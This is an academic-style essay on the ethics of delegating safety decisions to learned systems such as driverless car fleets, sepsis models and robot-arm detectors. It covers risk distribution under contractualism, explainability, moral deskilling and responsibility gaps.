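Many philosophers object that adding up gains and losses across people lets one person's gain offset another's loss. In T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, the test is instead whether anyone could reasonably reject the principle behind an action. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, explains two limits on objections to a principle. An objection has to concern what happens to a single person, so the slight discomfort of ten million people can never add up to a reason for killing one. It is also unreasonable to reject a principle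 because it burdens you if every alternative would burden someone else much more.

Contractualists disagree about when to measure the burden. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, measures it beforehand (ex ante). For a case like mass vaccination, where everyone faces the same odds, he treats the policy as a separate gamble for each person. Suppose everyone in the town also faces the same odds, and each resident's yearly chance of dying on the road drops from 100 in a million to 60. The fleet has a 55-in-a-million chance of saving her and a 15-in-a-million chance of killing her. Anyone who wants to stay alive should take that gamble, so nobody has a reasonable objection. The German panel also used the vaccination comparison when it discussed software for unavoidable crashes. It thought that programming a car to minimise the number of victims could be justifiable if this lowered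 every road user's risk equally.

Other contractualists look at the situation afterwards (ex post) and give a death full weight, however unlikely it was for any one person, but only when somebody will foreseeably suffer the harm. Endörfer puts the threshold at about one expected victim. At that level the chance of at least one victim is only about 63%, but the town can expect 15 such deaths, so some are practically certain.

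Each of the 15 would lose their life, so each has the strongest possible complaint against the fleet. But human drivers also kill people, and each of the 55 people the fleet would save has an equally strong complaint against keeping them. In the usual textbook case, air travel, a complaint like this seems decisive because debris from planes will eventually maim somebody on the ground, and no passenger would lose as much if flying stopped. In the town, the strongest complaints on each side are equal, and since the theory does not add complaints together, the result is a tie. Scanlon allows numbers to break a tie between equal burdens, which favours the fleet by 55 to 15.

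The tie-break brings back some of the counting that contractualism was meant to replace. Fried (2012), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues more generally that many contractualist principles are aggregation under another name, and that the rest would forbid virtually everything people do that puts others at some risk. James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, describes the same dilemma. Objections based on actual outcomes threaten most public policy, while objections based only on expected outcomes make contractualism hard to tell apart from cost-benefit analysis. For the evenly affected town, the dispute makes little practical difference because all these tests permit the fleet.

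### When workers carry the extra deaths

Suppose 10,000 of the residents work on the roads, repairing them, collecting rubbish or responding to crashes. Everyone else is a customer who travels in the cars. Suppose also that all 55 people the fleet saves are customers, and all 15 people it kills who would otherwise have lived are workers.

| | Deaths a year with human drivers | Deaths a year with the fleet | Yearly risk with human drivers | Yearly risk with the fleet |
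|---|---|---|---|---|
| 990,000 customers | 95 | 40 | 96 in a million | 40 in a million |
| 10,000 road workers | 5 | 20 | 500 in a million | 2,000 in a million |
| Whole town | 100 | 60 | 100 in a million | 60 in a million |

The bottom row is the same as before, but a worker's risk has quadrupled, from 1 in 2,000 a year to 1 in 500. Measured beforehand, each worker's risk is 1,500 in a million higher with the fleet, while each customer's is only 56 in a million higher with human drivers. The worker's added risk is about 27 times larger, so she can reasonably reject the fleet even though it saves 40 lives on balance. An average cannot settle the matter here because the fleet makes customers safer by putting workers in more danger.

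Oddly, measuring burdens afterwards gives the same answer for both versions of the town, because it compares 55 deaths with 15 in each and leaves out the risk people lived with. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, proposes counting both the harm people suffer and the risk they live under. This seems right for the road workers, who have a complaint about the danger even in a year when they come home unhurt.

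Measuring risk beforehand also has a flaw, because the same number of deaths adds less to each person's risk when the group is larger. Suppose half the town worked on the roads. The same 15 extra deaths would add only 30 in a million to each worker's risk, while the fleet would cut each customer's risk by 110 in a million. Each customer would have more at stake than each worker, so the workers' objection would fail, even though just as many workers would die.

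*Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020), a report by a European Commission expert group, closes this gap with a stricter rule that no category of road user should face more risk than under a suitable benchmark for conventional driving. Less congestion or pollution cannot make up for extra injuries, and the rule applies separately to each new model or software update. The fleet fails this rule whether the town has 10,000 or 500,000 road workers.

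Much then depends on which categories we choose. The expert group lists pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and vehicle passengers. Koopman and Widen suggest many more, including road workers, children, people with limited mobility, people with darker skin and wearers of distinctive ethnic clothing. If we divide people finely enough, almost any change will make somebody worse off, and the groups will be too small for us to measure the effect. It makes sense to start with groups that share something a learned system might systematically get wrong, such as their clothing, posture or where they stand.

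Koopman and Widen imagine a fleet that halves road deaths but kills only children getting on or off school buses. They don't expect anything so extreme, but Austin officials reported that Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses after a software update, according to Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error*. A single rate for all crashes would reveal little about a fault like that. The broader figures show no sign that Waymo's cars shift danger to people outside them. Waymo has reported 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than its benchmark for human drivers, and 81% fewer with motorcyclists. The figures don't separate out road workers or children.

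### Consent, compensation and profit

Consent could in principle justify an unequal risk, but only passengers are really free to refuse it. Requiring everyone's agreement would not work either, because any resident could veto every car in town, including those with human drivers.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson suggests a standard that does not depend on individual consent. In *The Ethics of Risk* (2013), he argues that people have a right not to be put at risk by others, which may be overridden only if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. Ordinary traffic can meet this standard, since most people both impose its risks and benefit from it. The fleet also meets it when everyone's risk falls, including that of pedestrians who never ride in the cars. The 10,000 road workers are not part of such an exchange, because their risk rises to reduce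 other people's.

Compensation might bring them back into it. Endörfer discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and loses an arm to debris from a plane. Ten million people live under flight paths with the same one-in-a-million lifetime risk. If only the risk beforehand counts as a burden, the most anyone owes Jeb is a trivial payment for a one-in-a-million chance of losing an arm. Endörfer calls this callous. He argues that Jeb should receive compensation for the arm, and that only a view that looks at burdens afterwards can explain why.

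The difference is large for the road workers. If a death is valued at $10 million for illustration, the fleet's operator could pay each of the 10,000 workers $15,000 a year for the extra danger, or pay $10 million to each of the 15 bereaved families. Either way it spends $150 million. The first scheme gives a bereaved family no more than the family of a worker who survived, while the second gives surviving workers nothing for facing four times the risk. If both the harm and the exposure matter, the operator owes something for each. Neither payment helps the person who has died, so reducing the danger to the workers should come first where possible.

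If the service is profitable only because the operator doesn't pay the $150 million, part of its profit comes from risk that workers bear without compensation. *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* treats such a burden as an injustice when it comes without adequate compensation. Early release raises a similar problem, since the public shares the danger while the software learns on the road, but the company owns the improved software. Sharing crash data with safety agencies, which that report recommends, would return some of the benefit to the people who bore the risk.

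### Safer than whom?

All of this assumed that the town's 100 deaths under human drivers were the right comparison. Sparrow and Howard point out that a small share of drivers, mostly young or reckless, cause most fatal crashes, so a machine can be safer than the average driver without being safer than most drivers. They think someone who judges policies by their overall consequences should accept the average as the threshold, while someone who emphasises duties to each individual might want the machine to be safer than most drivers, or even the best one. They expect machines to meet the higher threshold soon after the lower one, and prefer the average until then.

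But the difference affects what the town should do. Suppose reckless drivers cover 5% of the miles and cause 50 of the 100 deaths. Careful drivers cause the other 50 over 95% of the miles, so if everybody drove like them there would be about 53 deaths. The fleet, with 60 deaths, is safer than the average driver but less safe than the careful ones. If the town used it to replace only the reckless drivers, the careful drivers would still cause 50 deaths and the machines about 3. Banning all human driving would cause about seven more deaths a year than banning only the reckless drivers. On safety grounds, a ban for everyone makes sense only if the machines are also safer than the careful drivers they would replace.

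A fair comparison also sets the learned driver against a human in an equally well-equipped car. Koopman and Widen warn against crediting the software with gains that come from other equipment. A new driverless car has automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack, so it could have a better record than the average car and still be safer with a person driving. Koopman and Widen cite an analysis of one early automation feature that estimated 11% more crashes with the feature on than off, even though the cars did much better than the national fleet. Waymo kept its lead when compared with the newest human-driven cars.

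If robotaxis mainly replace taxis, professional drivers are a better comparison than the general public. A 2026 report used this comparison to argue that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than New York's ride-hail drivers. The comparison is reasonable, but the evidence was poor. *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026) reports that a third of the statistical case was one crash in San Francisco, in which a Tesla doing 98 miles per hour hit a line of stopped cars and killed someone in one of them. The victim's car then bumped an empty Waymo waiting at a red light.

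A city deciding how to spend money on road safety should also compare driverless cars with its other options. Bailey and Erickson (2019), in *Selling AI*, argue that promoters' talk of lives saved has crowded out discussion of other ways to make roads safer. These include driver assistance in ordinary cars, lower speed limits and better public transport. Some can be combined with driverless cars, and Sparrow and Howard themselves propose driverless minibuses to and from railway stations. If automatic braking and lower speed limits could bring the town down to 55 deaths, safety would be a poor reason to choose the fleet, with its 60 deaths. RAND's argument about the harm of waiting applies to these measures too, and a city can lower a speed limit without waiting for software to improve.

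## Can delegation be wrong even when the system is safer?

Delegating a safety decision can be wrong even when the system is safer, mainly when the system decides who bears a risk. It is seldom wrong when the system only has to stop in time. Suppose the imaginary town bought a fleet that lowered everyone's risk, including the road workers', and that no cheaper measure would do as well. Some philosophers would still object. They might say that a machine cannot have moral reasons for what it does, or that people have a right to an explanation or a human decision. They might also say that engineers would have to choose in advance whom a car hits, or that people who stop making safety judgements forget how to make them.

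### A soldier without a conscience

The objection about moral reasons was first made against autonomous weapons. In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued that such weapons would be wrong to use even if they made moral decisions as well as soldiers do. *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Dombrovszki, 2021) sets out their reasoning. Whoever decides matters of life and death must act for the right reasons, and a machine cannot act for moral reasons, so a machine should not decide such matters. Their example is a sociopath who joins the army in a just war, perhaps because he loves following orders. He obeys the laws of war and attacks only legitimate targets, but the harm he does means nothing to him. They argue that anyone uneasy about sending him to fight should be just as uneasy about autonomous weapons.

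Purves and his two co-authors saw that their argument might also rule out driverless cars, and gave two reasons for treating cars differently. Driverless cars are meant to make travel safer, and they rarely make lethal decisions, while autonomous weapons make them all the time. Dombrovszki thinks both reasons are weak. He would count only accidental killings of civilians, because soldiers are legitimate targets in a just war, and this leaves little difference in numbers between weapons and cars. He adds that armies could also use autonomous weapons to protect innocent people. Purves and his co-authors were cautious about the distinction, and allowed that perhaps no autonomous system is good enough to make life-and-death decisions.

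A clearer difference is that a weapon working as intended selects a person and kills them, while a braking system working as intended harms nobody. If someone dies, it is usually because the braking system failed to detect them or could not stop in time. Nobody selected that person, for good reasons or bad ones. A human driver who brakes for a child doesn't weigh the child's life either, because she has no time to. Her moral reasons mattered earlier, when she chose to drive slowly past the school. With a learned system, the people who set its speed and following distance make those earlier choices, and they can make them for moral reasons.

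The light curtain around the robot arm has no moral reasons either, and nobody thinks a human guard should replace it. Purves and his co-authors could reply that a curtain doesn't choose anything. They accept that a landmine able to tell soldiers from civilians would raise an objection that an ordinary mine does not, although it might be better overall. By the same reasoning, the camera network would have a moral defect that the curtain lacks, even if the network protected workers better. That is hard to believe, because both devices can only stop the arm.

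Other philosophers reject the argument even for weapons. Simpson (2024) calls it unsound in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, and *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* considers the reply that such weapons could preserve human life. Susan and Michael Anderson design ethical decision procedures for machines. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), they write that machines lack the qualities that make people morally responsible, and that this is good because nobody wants a machine that can act unethically.

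The objection is stronger when a system shares out something people need. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, point out that many of the decisions being handed to machines concern who receives benefits and who carries burdens. A sepsis model would be making such a decision if it gave the last intensive care bed to one patient rather than another, but not if it only prompted a nurse to check on a patient.

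### Must the system explain itself?

A patient who doesn't get the bed can reasonably ask why. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that high-stakes decisions should rest on models people can understand. She calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. Developers often add a second model to explain the first, but Rudin argues that the explanation must sometimes be wrong, because one that always matched the original could replace it. Even when an explanation matches the model's output, it can give the wrong reasons. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal record, both of which correlate with race in the data. A second model could use race to reproduce many of those predictions, and a defendant who relied on it as an explanation would wrongly believe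 that the first model had counted his race against him.

Rudin also argues that readable models can be as accurate as opaque ones. Her main example is COMPAS, a secret commercial score that American courts use to predict rearrest from more than 130 inputs. On data from one Florida county, a model with three rules, based on age, sex and past offences, did about as well. Long forms also make mistakes more likely. If people mistype 1% of the entries, the chance of at least one error among 130 entries is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%.

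The philosopher Alex John London argued the opposite about medicine in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still not certain how lithium steadies mood. Other treatments had a convincing explanation but did harm. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible, on the theory that this would stop cancer from returning, until trials disproved it. London concludes that when doctors know so little about causes, careful testing matters more than explanation, and that a general preference for simple models over more accurate ones would lead to deaths.

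London's comparison with drugs has a weakness. An aspirin tablet is the same in every hospital, but how well a learned model works depends on local records and habits. Epic's updated sepsis model, for example, did better in some hospitals than in others. London partly addresses this by proposing that regulators limit each system to the specific tasks for which someone has tested it, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. He also wants tests at several sites.

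Epic's first sepsis model gives some support to both sides. It was a regression model, a fairly simple type, and was a black box mainly because Epic kept its details private. Outside testing revealed how poorly it worked, as London would expect. But if Epic had published the model and its definition of sepsis, hospitals might have noticed before switching it on that it was partly detecting what doctors already suspected.

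Readable models seem to be only slightly less accurate than black boxes on tabular data. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) compared four types of black box with a readable additive model, in which each input contributes separately to the score. Across their real datasets, the average AUC was 0.917 for the black boxes and 0.900 for the additive model, which means the black boxes would correctly rank about 17 more of every 1,000 pairs of one positive and one negative case. They also rebuilt the black boxes' predictions from explanations alone, and the best method reached 0.895. Selbæk and Hammer think these results are some evidence against Rudin's view, because a user can keep the more accurate model and still learn nearly as much from its explanations, but they don't claim to have settled the matter.

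The other side can point to the Rashomon effect, the statisticians' term for many models fitting any dataset about equally well. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) argues that this effect is incompatible with a general trade-off between accuracy and simplicity, as long as "simple" includes additive models like the one Selbæk and Hammer tested. Selbæk and Hammer still found a small trade-off. An AUC cannot show whether a difference of 0.017 would save any patients, so a hospital choosing between two such models would need a trial to find out.

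The Rashomon effect also creates a problem for consent. If several medical models are equally valid but give the same patient different predictions, her treatment may depend on which one the hospital happened to install. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) argues that patients cannot meaningfully consent to decisions whose rationale varies in this way. The same study found that models with more capacity can be both more accurate and more stable, so using simpler models may not solve the problem.

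Staff also have to act on a model's output. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* responds to the charge that preferring readable models is a "lethal prejudice". It points out that clinicians may prefer such models, which is itself a reason for designers to care about readability. A more accurate model will help nobody if nurses ignore it. A readable model also lets staff see what it leaves out. Rudin notes that COMPAS does not factor in the seriousness of the current crime, and that many judges may not know this.

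Whether delegation is wrong also depends on how much is delegated. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviews the arguments on both sides and finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical system that lacks an explanation. European data protection law makes a similar distinction. As Rudin recounts, it gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based *solely* on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them.

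These arguments don't carry over easily to cars and robot arms. Rudin's claim about accuracy is strongest for records with meaningful entries, such as age or number of arrests, and she accepts that deep learning has a large advantage with images. In the half second before a collision, a pedestrian cannot use an explanation and no human can make a considered decision. Explanations matter more afterwards, when people want to know who is to blame.

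Rudin suggests a law against using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. For the robot arm, the effect of such a law would depend on what counts as performance. The light curtain follows a rule anyone can read, and it stops the arm for people at least as dependably as the cameras do. The law would forbid the cameras if only safety counted, but allow them if production counted too, because with them the arm can keep working when a cart goes past.

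### Choosing whom to hit

A driver who swerves into a cyclist to avoid a lorry has usually panicked, and most people can forgive that. New America's *The Moral Gray Space of AI Decisions* (2018) points out that a driverless car's swerve is different because its developers wrote or trained the response in advance. Even if the response is reasonable, it looks more like premeditated injury than an accident, and the objection is that nobody should plan whom to hit.

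Researchers at MIT asked the public how such a plan should look. In their online game, the Moral Machine, players saw a driverless car about to crash and chose between what would happen if it stayed on course and what would happen if it swerved. The scenarios varied nine factors, including how many people would die, their age and sex, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. According to MIT News, the game collected nearly 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. About 2.3 million people took part.

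Robohub's *How should autonomous vehicles be programmed* reports that players of an online game most strongly preferred saving people over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was weaker in a group of countries the researchers called "eastern", which included many in Asia. Most players also spared law-abiding bystanders over jaywalkers. The players were volunteers who had found the game, so even 40 million answers may not represent the public.

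According to iMOVE's summary, Germany's Ethics Commission rules out any distinction by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution when an accident is unavoidable, so cars could not follow people's preference for saving the young. The Commission seems right, because an 80-year-old's claim not to be killed doesn't become weaker when many strangers would rather save someone younger. The rule applies only to unavoidable accidents, so a car may still slow down near a school because children run into the road.

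Several philosophers think the game is about the wrong question. It resembles the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which someone can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In 2016 Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids argued that this is a poor model for programming cars. The person in the thought experiment makes a single choice, knows exactly what will happen and can ignore legal responsibility, whereas companies and regulators decide how a car will behave well in advance, work with probabilities and remain responsible for the results. Johannes Himmelreich argued in 2018 that a car with enough control to determine who is hit could usually avoid the crash. He thinks philosophers should pay more attention to ordinary situations, such as a car approaching a pedestrian crossing.

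Ordinary driving also involves choosing who bears a risk. In New America's example, a car in the middle lane of a highway has a lorry on one side and a small car on the other. Moving away from the lorry transfers some risk to the people in the small car, who haven't agreed to this and probably don't notice. The same happens when a car overtakes a cyclist. Waymo's fleet drives more than half a million miles a day, so if its cars overtook one cyclist every 100 miles, they would make this choice over 5,000 times a day.

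Suppose that when cars pass between a cyclist and another vehicle and keep to the centre of their lane, eight cyclists and one person in another vehicle die for every billion passes. Suppose too that each group's risk halves with every extra 25 centimetres of room and doubles with every 25 centimetres lost. These numbers are invented to illustrate the choice of where in the lane a car should drive.

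| Position of the passing car | Cyclists killed per billion passes | People in other vehicles killed per billion passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the lane | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 25 cm further from the cyclist | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 50 cm further from the cyclist | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 75 cm further from the cyclist | 1 | 8 | 9 |

Moving over by either 25 or 50 centimetres saves three lives compared with staying in the centre, so the death toll gives no reason to prefer either distance. But the choice determines whether cyclists or people in other vehicles bear most of the risk. The German rule on personal features doesn't help, because riding a bicycle isn't one. Cyclists have no protection and pose little danger to anyone else, which is a good argument for 50 centimetres. But even moving 25 centimetres doubles the risk to people in other vehicles, which conflicts with the European expert group's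 rule that no category of road user should be worse off.

Human drivers choose every day how much room to leave other road users, without thinking about it, and each does it differently. Because a fleet does it the same way everywhere, its distribution of risk is easier to measure and change. But the developers of a learned system may never have chosen a distance. If they trained the car on recordings of human drivers, it may have picked up those drivers' habits. They would then have to measure how much room the car leaves for each kind of road user and say whether they think it is fair. New America similarly calls for openness, and warns that developers are making public policy without realising it. It also gives the example of navigation apps, which can send streams of cars through quiet streets where children play.

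Engineers can sometimes prove that a machine follows a stated policy. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) describes ETHAN, a system tested on scenarios with unmanned aircraft. A planner proposes several actions and labels each with the principles it would violate, such as not colliding with people. ETHAN chooses among them using a written ranking of those principles. Dennis and Fisher used model checking, which searches every state a program can reach, to prove that ETHAN violates a principle only when every other option is worse. The proof takes the planner's labels and the ranking as given, so people still have to decide the ranking.

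### Losing the skill

The philosopher Shannon Vallor has argued that automation can cause "moral deskilling", weakening people's moral skills much as machines once made craft skills rare. On her account, people learn to make good moral judgements through practice, so someone who hands a kind of judgement over to a machine may lose the ability to make it. This would be a loss even if the machine never made a mistake, because people would still have to judge what it ought to do.

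The best evidence so far concerns technical skill. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* of colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres started using AI to find growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Because this was a before-and-after comparison, changes in the patients or in the doctors' workload may explain part of the drop.

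People who learn with an AI assistant may also fail to acquire a skill in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. The group with the assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the group without it. The largest difference was on questions about finding and fixing errors, the skill people need most when they check a machine's work.

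The two studies suggest that people can get worse at a judgement, or never learn it well, when a machine helps them make it. This supports only part of Vallor's argument, because neither study measured moral skill. We don't know whether a machine's help has the same effect on noticing that someone is in danger or deciding how much caution they deserve. Nurses who rely on sepsis alerts would be a good group to study, because their work involves both kinds of skill.

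People have given up many skills without much regret, and a safer machine may be worth the loss. If a robotaxi never hands over control, it hardly matters whether its passengers can drive. The loss matters more when people still have to handle the hard cases, as when a nurse has to spot the patient the alert missed. Hospitals could keep nurses in practice by switching off the alerts on some shifts, but if the alerts save lives, this would put patients on those shifts at greater risk. Having nurses practice on simulated cases would avoid this problem.

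Driverless cars also leave moral judgements to fewer people. Every human driver decides how much room to give a cyclist, but in a driverless fleet a small team of engineers decides for every car. Some of them may never have cycled in the city where the cars drive. They could still decide better than most drivers if they had the time and the data, and had to give reasons for their choice. Vallor herself thinks technology could strengthen moral skills as well as weaken them.

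### Which objections could better proof answer?

The worry about deskilling is the easiest to answer with evidence. Hospitals could regularly test staff without the alerts. If staff kept their skills, or regained them through simulated practice, little of the objection would remain.

Better proof could only partly meet the demand for explanations. A trial showing that an opaque sepsis model saves lives would be a strong reason to use it, and may be reason enough if the model only issues alerts that a nurse then checks. But a patient could not learn from the trial why she in particular didn't get a bed, and it would not help her challenge the decision.

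Measurement can show how much danger a car's driving poses to cyclists, and formal proof can sometimes show that a system follows its policy, but neither can show that the policy distributes risk fairly. The people who share the road, or someone with authority to act for them, have to decide that.

The objection that machines lack moral reasons applies even if the machine performs well, so proof of good performance cannot answer it. But Purves and his co-authors accept that other considerations could outweigh it, such as the machine making much better decisions than people would. The objection seems to carry very little weight against a system that only has to brake in time.

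## Who answers for the harm, and does a human supervisor help?

When a learned system injures someone, usually at least one person ought to answer for it, and often several should. Some philosophers disagree because they think learning machines create a responsibility gap, where a machine causes harm and nobody can fairly be held responsible. The usual remedy is to have a human supervise the machine. This helps when the supervisor can tell that something is wrong and has time to act. Otherwise she prevents few accidents but may still be the one taken to court.

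### How a learning machine could leave nobody to blame

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) gave the argument its name, and *Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applied it to weapons. Their combined argument is roughly as follows.

1. A person is responsible for a harm only if she had control over what caused it and knew the relevant facts.
2. Nobody who makes or runs a learning machine has that control and knowledge over each thing it does.
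3. The machine cannot be responsible either.
4. So when the machine causes harm, there may be nobody who is responsible.
5. It is a serious moral problem if nobody is responsible for such a harm.

Matthias uses examples of everyday machines to argue that control is lacking (step 2). In one, a lift in an office tower learns by trial and error where people will be waiting. One day it leaves an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer might be able to prove that waiting times will eventually become as short as possible, but could not have predicted this delay, because the lift had changed its own settings while running. In another, a pet robot learns to gallop because this saves battery power, and it runs into a child. Mistakes like these are part of how the machines learn. Matthias doesn't expect people to give up such machines, so he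 thinks morality and law will have to adapt.

Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers, and argues that nobody can fairly be blamed. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could attack the wrong targets, and they don't control what it has learned since, much as parents don't control their grown-up children. Blaming the officer who sent it is unfair if the aircraft really chose its own target. Blaming the aircraft would make sense only if we could punish it, and it cannot suffer. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are too young to be responsible themselves. He concludes that armies should not use these weapons, because we owe even our enemies someone who can answer for their deaths.

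The claim about control is weaker for the systems that brake cars and stop robot arms. Matthias's machines keep learning while they work, but the parameters of a safety system normally stay fixed between updates, and somebody decides to install each update. The claim also sets a very high standard for foresight. A company that makes brakes cannot predict which one will fail, yet we still hold it responsible for how often they fail. Matthias rejects this reply in a footnote. He writes that even if 97% of lifts run almost perfectly, that does not rule out errors, so it does not help settle who is responsible. But functional safety relies on numbers like this. An engineer who designs a protective stop to performance level d accepts up to one dangerous failure in a million hours. She helped decide how often the stop may fail, even though she cannot know which worker will be standing there when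 it does.

Sparrow makes a similar concession about the weapons of his day. He compares them to long-range artillery, whose users accept that some shells will land in the wrong place. The responsibility gap he describes arises only when machines act on something like beliefs and values of their own, and a network that detects people in camera images is far from having those.

### Five replies

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, doubts that gaps are common (step 4) and that they matter much when they occur (step 5). He describes an engineer who deploys an autonomous vehicle without trying to find or reduce its risks. When it injures bystanders, she is plainly to blame, even though she could not have predicted exactly what it would do. Carelessness and malice remain blameworthy no matter how independently the machine acts, so a gap can arise only when everyone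 involved took proper care. Königs asks those who believe in gaps to identify such cases.

This leaves little room for a responsibility gap in the robot arm case. A maker who knows that its detector misses crouching people and sells it anyway is reckless, and one who never tested for crouching is probably negligent. The remaining case is a maker who tested widely and still missed something that no competent engineer would have thought of. When an ordinary machine fails that way, we call it an accident. Da Silva (2024) similarly argues in *Responsibility Gaps* that someone who loses a house in a storm may want a person to blame, but if everyone did what they reasonably could to limit the damage, there is no gap, because there is no good reason to think somebody should be responsible.

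Königs answers the worry that gaps would encourage carelessness by arguing that careless people can still be blamed, sued for damages and punished, all of which discourage carelessness. He also rejects Sparrow's argument from respect. He argues that a government could show respect for people killed by its machines in other ways, such as building a monument, and that the best way to respect civilians is to avoid killing them, which might require using the machines.

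Champagne (2025), in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, replies that Königs contradicts himself. He argues that a responsibility gap is a problem by definition, just as a calamity is, so nobody can consistently admit that gaps exist and be relaxed about them. The dispute is mostly about a word. Königs had already said he would deny that there are any gaps if they had to be problematic by definition, and Champagne says he would count that denial as progress.

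Champagne's second point is stronger. Königs wants engineers to foresee and limit what their machines do, but they can't if a machine is truly autonomous. Champagne compares such a machine to the cartoon gun in *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, whose bullets are little cowboys that choose their own direction. He suggests that we would not blame a police officer for where the bullets went, and that we should not issue the gun. Still, an officer who knowingly fired it into a crowd seems blameworthy to me in the way Königs describes, and so does any engineer who releases an unpredictable machine among people.

 

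Champagne also accepts that only autonomy in a strict sense, close to free will, creates a responsibility gap, and that nobody has yet built a robot with such autonomy. So by his own account, today's cars and robot arms leave no gap.

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, deny that there are any gaps (step 4). They argue that some harms are accidents for which nobody deserves blame, and that designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame for the rest. In *Artificial agents* (Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, 2024), they compare this indirect blame to that of a drunk driver, who may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash but is to blame because he could have prevented it while he was still sober.

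Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think the real fault is a control gap. A machine has causal control over what happens but may lack the kind of control that a morally competent person would use, and so it exposes people to more risk than is acceptable. Whoever builds or runs the machine has a duty to close that gap. They list four ways to do so: giving the machine moral agency, keeping it under meaningful human control, safety engineering, and social control. This is the most useful of the replies for an engineer, because testing can reveal a control gap before anyone gets hurt. But it depends on a standard of acceptable risk, and the town's road workers showed that a low average is not enough to make a risk acceptable.

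It also offers little to the family of someone who dies in a blameless accident. Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, offers them more. He argues that AI creates too many responsible people, not too few, and rejects the demand for control and foresight (step 1). By responsibility he means answerability, the duty to account for one's conduct to those it harmed. A person has this duty if she caused a harm she was obliged to guard against, even if she did nothing wrong. Kiener starts from the philosopher Bernard Williams's case of a careful lorry driver who kills a child through bad luck. The driver isn't to blame, but it would be appalling if he told the parents that the death had nothing to do with him.

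With a driverless car, many people are in the driver's position. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol designs software that speeds the car up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a brief break in the fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip badly in the wet. Together, these decisions cause a crash that neither would have caused alone. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan must each answer for the whole crash, because a person's responsibility does not shrink when more people are involved. The same applies to the testers, consultants and regulators who contributed.

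Kiener changes what "responsible" means, so he doesn't show that somebody is always to blame. But the new meaning fits what bereaved families often ask for, which is an explanation and an admission of involvement. In practice, though, a family with twenty people to ask may get an answer from none of them. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) distinguishes this problem of many hands from a true responsibility gap. When the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized in 1987, killing nearly 200 people, a crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the design was poor. Several people were responsible, but it was hard to work out who was responsible for what.

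The last reply is that the gap exists but is not always bad (step 5). Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, starts from choices in which every option wrongs or fails somebody. People cope by pretending that the choice was not tragic, by passing it to someone else, or by making it and living with the guilt. Passing it to a machine spares everyone that burden, but only if we accept that nobody is responsible for the result. A doctor with one intensive care bed and two dying patients might well be grateful for this, but the patient who doesn't get the bed has less reason to be, since she loses the person who could have told her why. Danaher's argument also doesn't apply to a robot arm that fails to stop, because nobody faced a tragic choice.

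### What is left for the human to do

Appointing a human supervisor may not solve the problem that nobody controls the machine. Matthias argues that a diagnostic system meant for places without a specialist would be pointless if a specialist had to check each diagnosis. Other machines react too fast for anyone to follow, or use information that the supervisor lacks. Sparrow adds that a human who makes the final decision may still depend on the machine for all her information. A fighter pilot who fires at an icon marked "enemy" has made the decision, but the software that labelled the icon largely determined it. A nurse who sees only a sepsis score is in a similar position.

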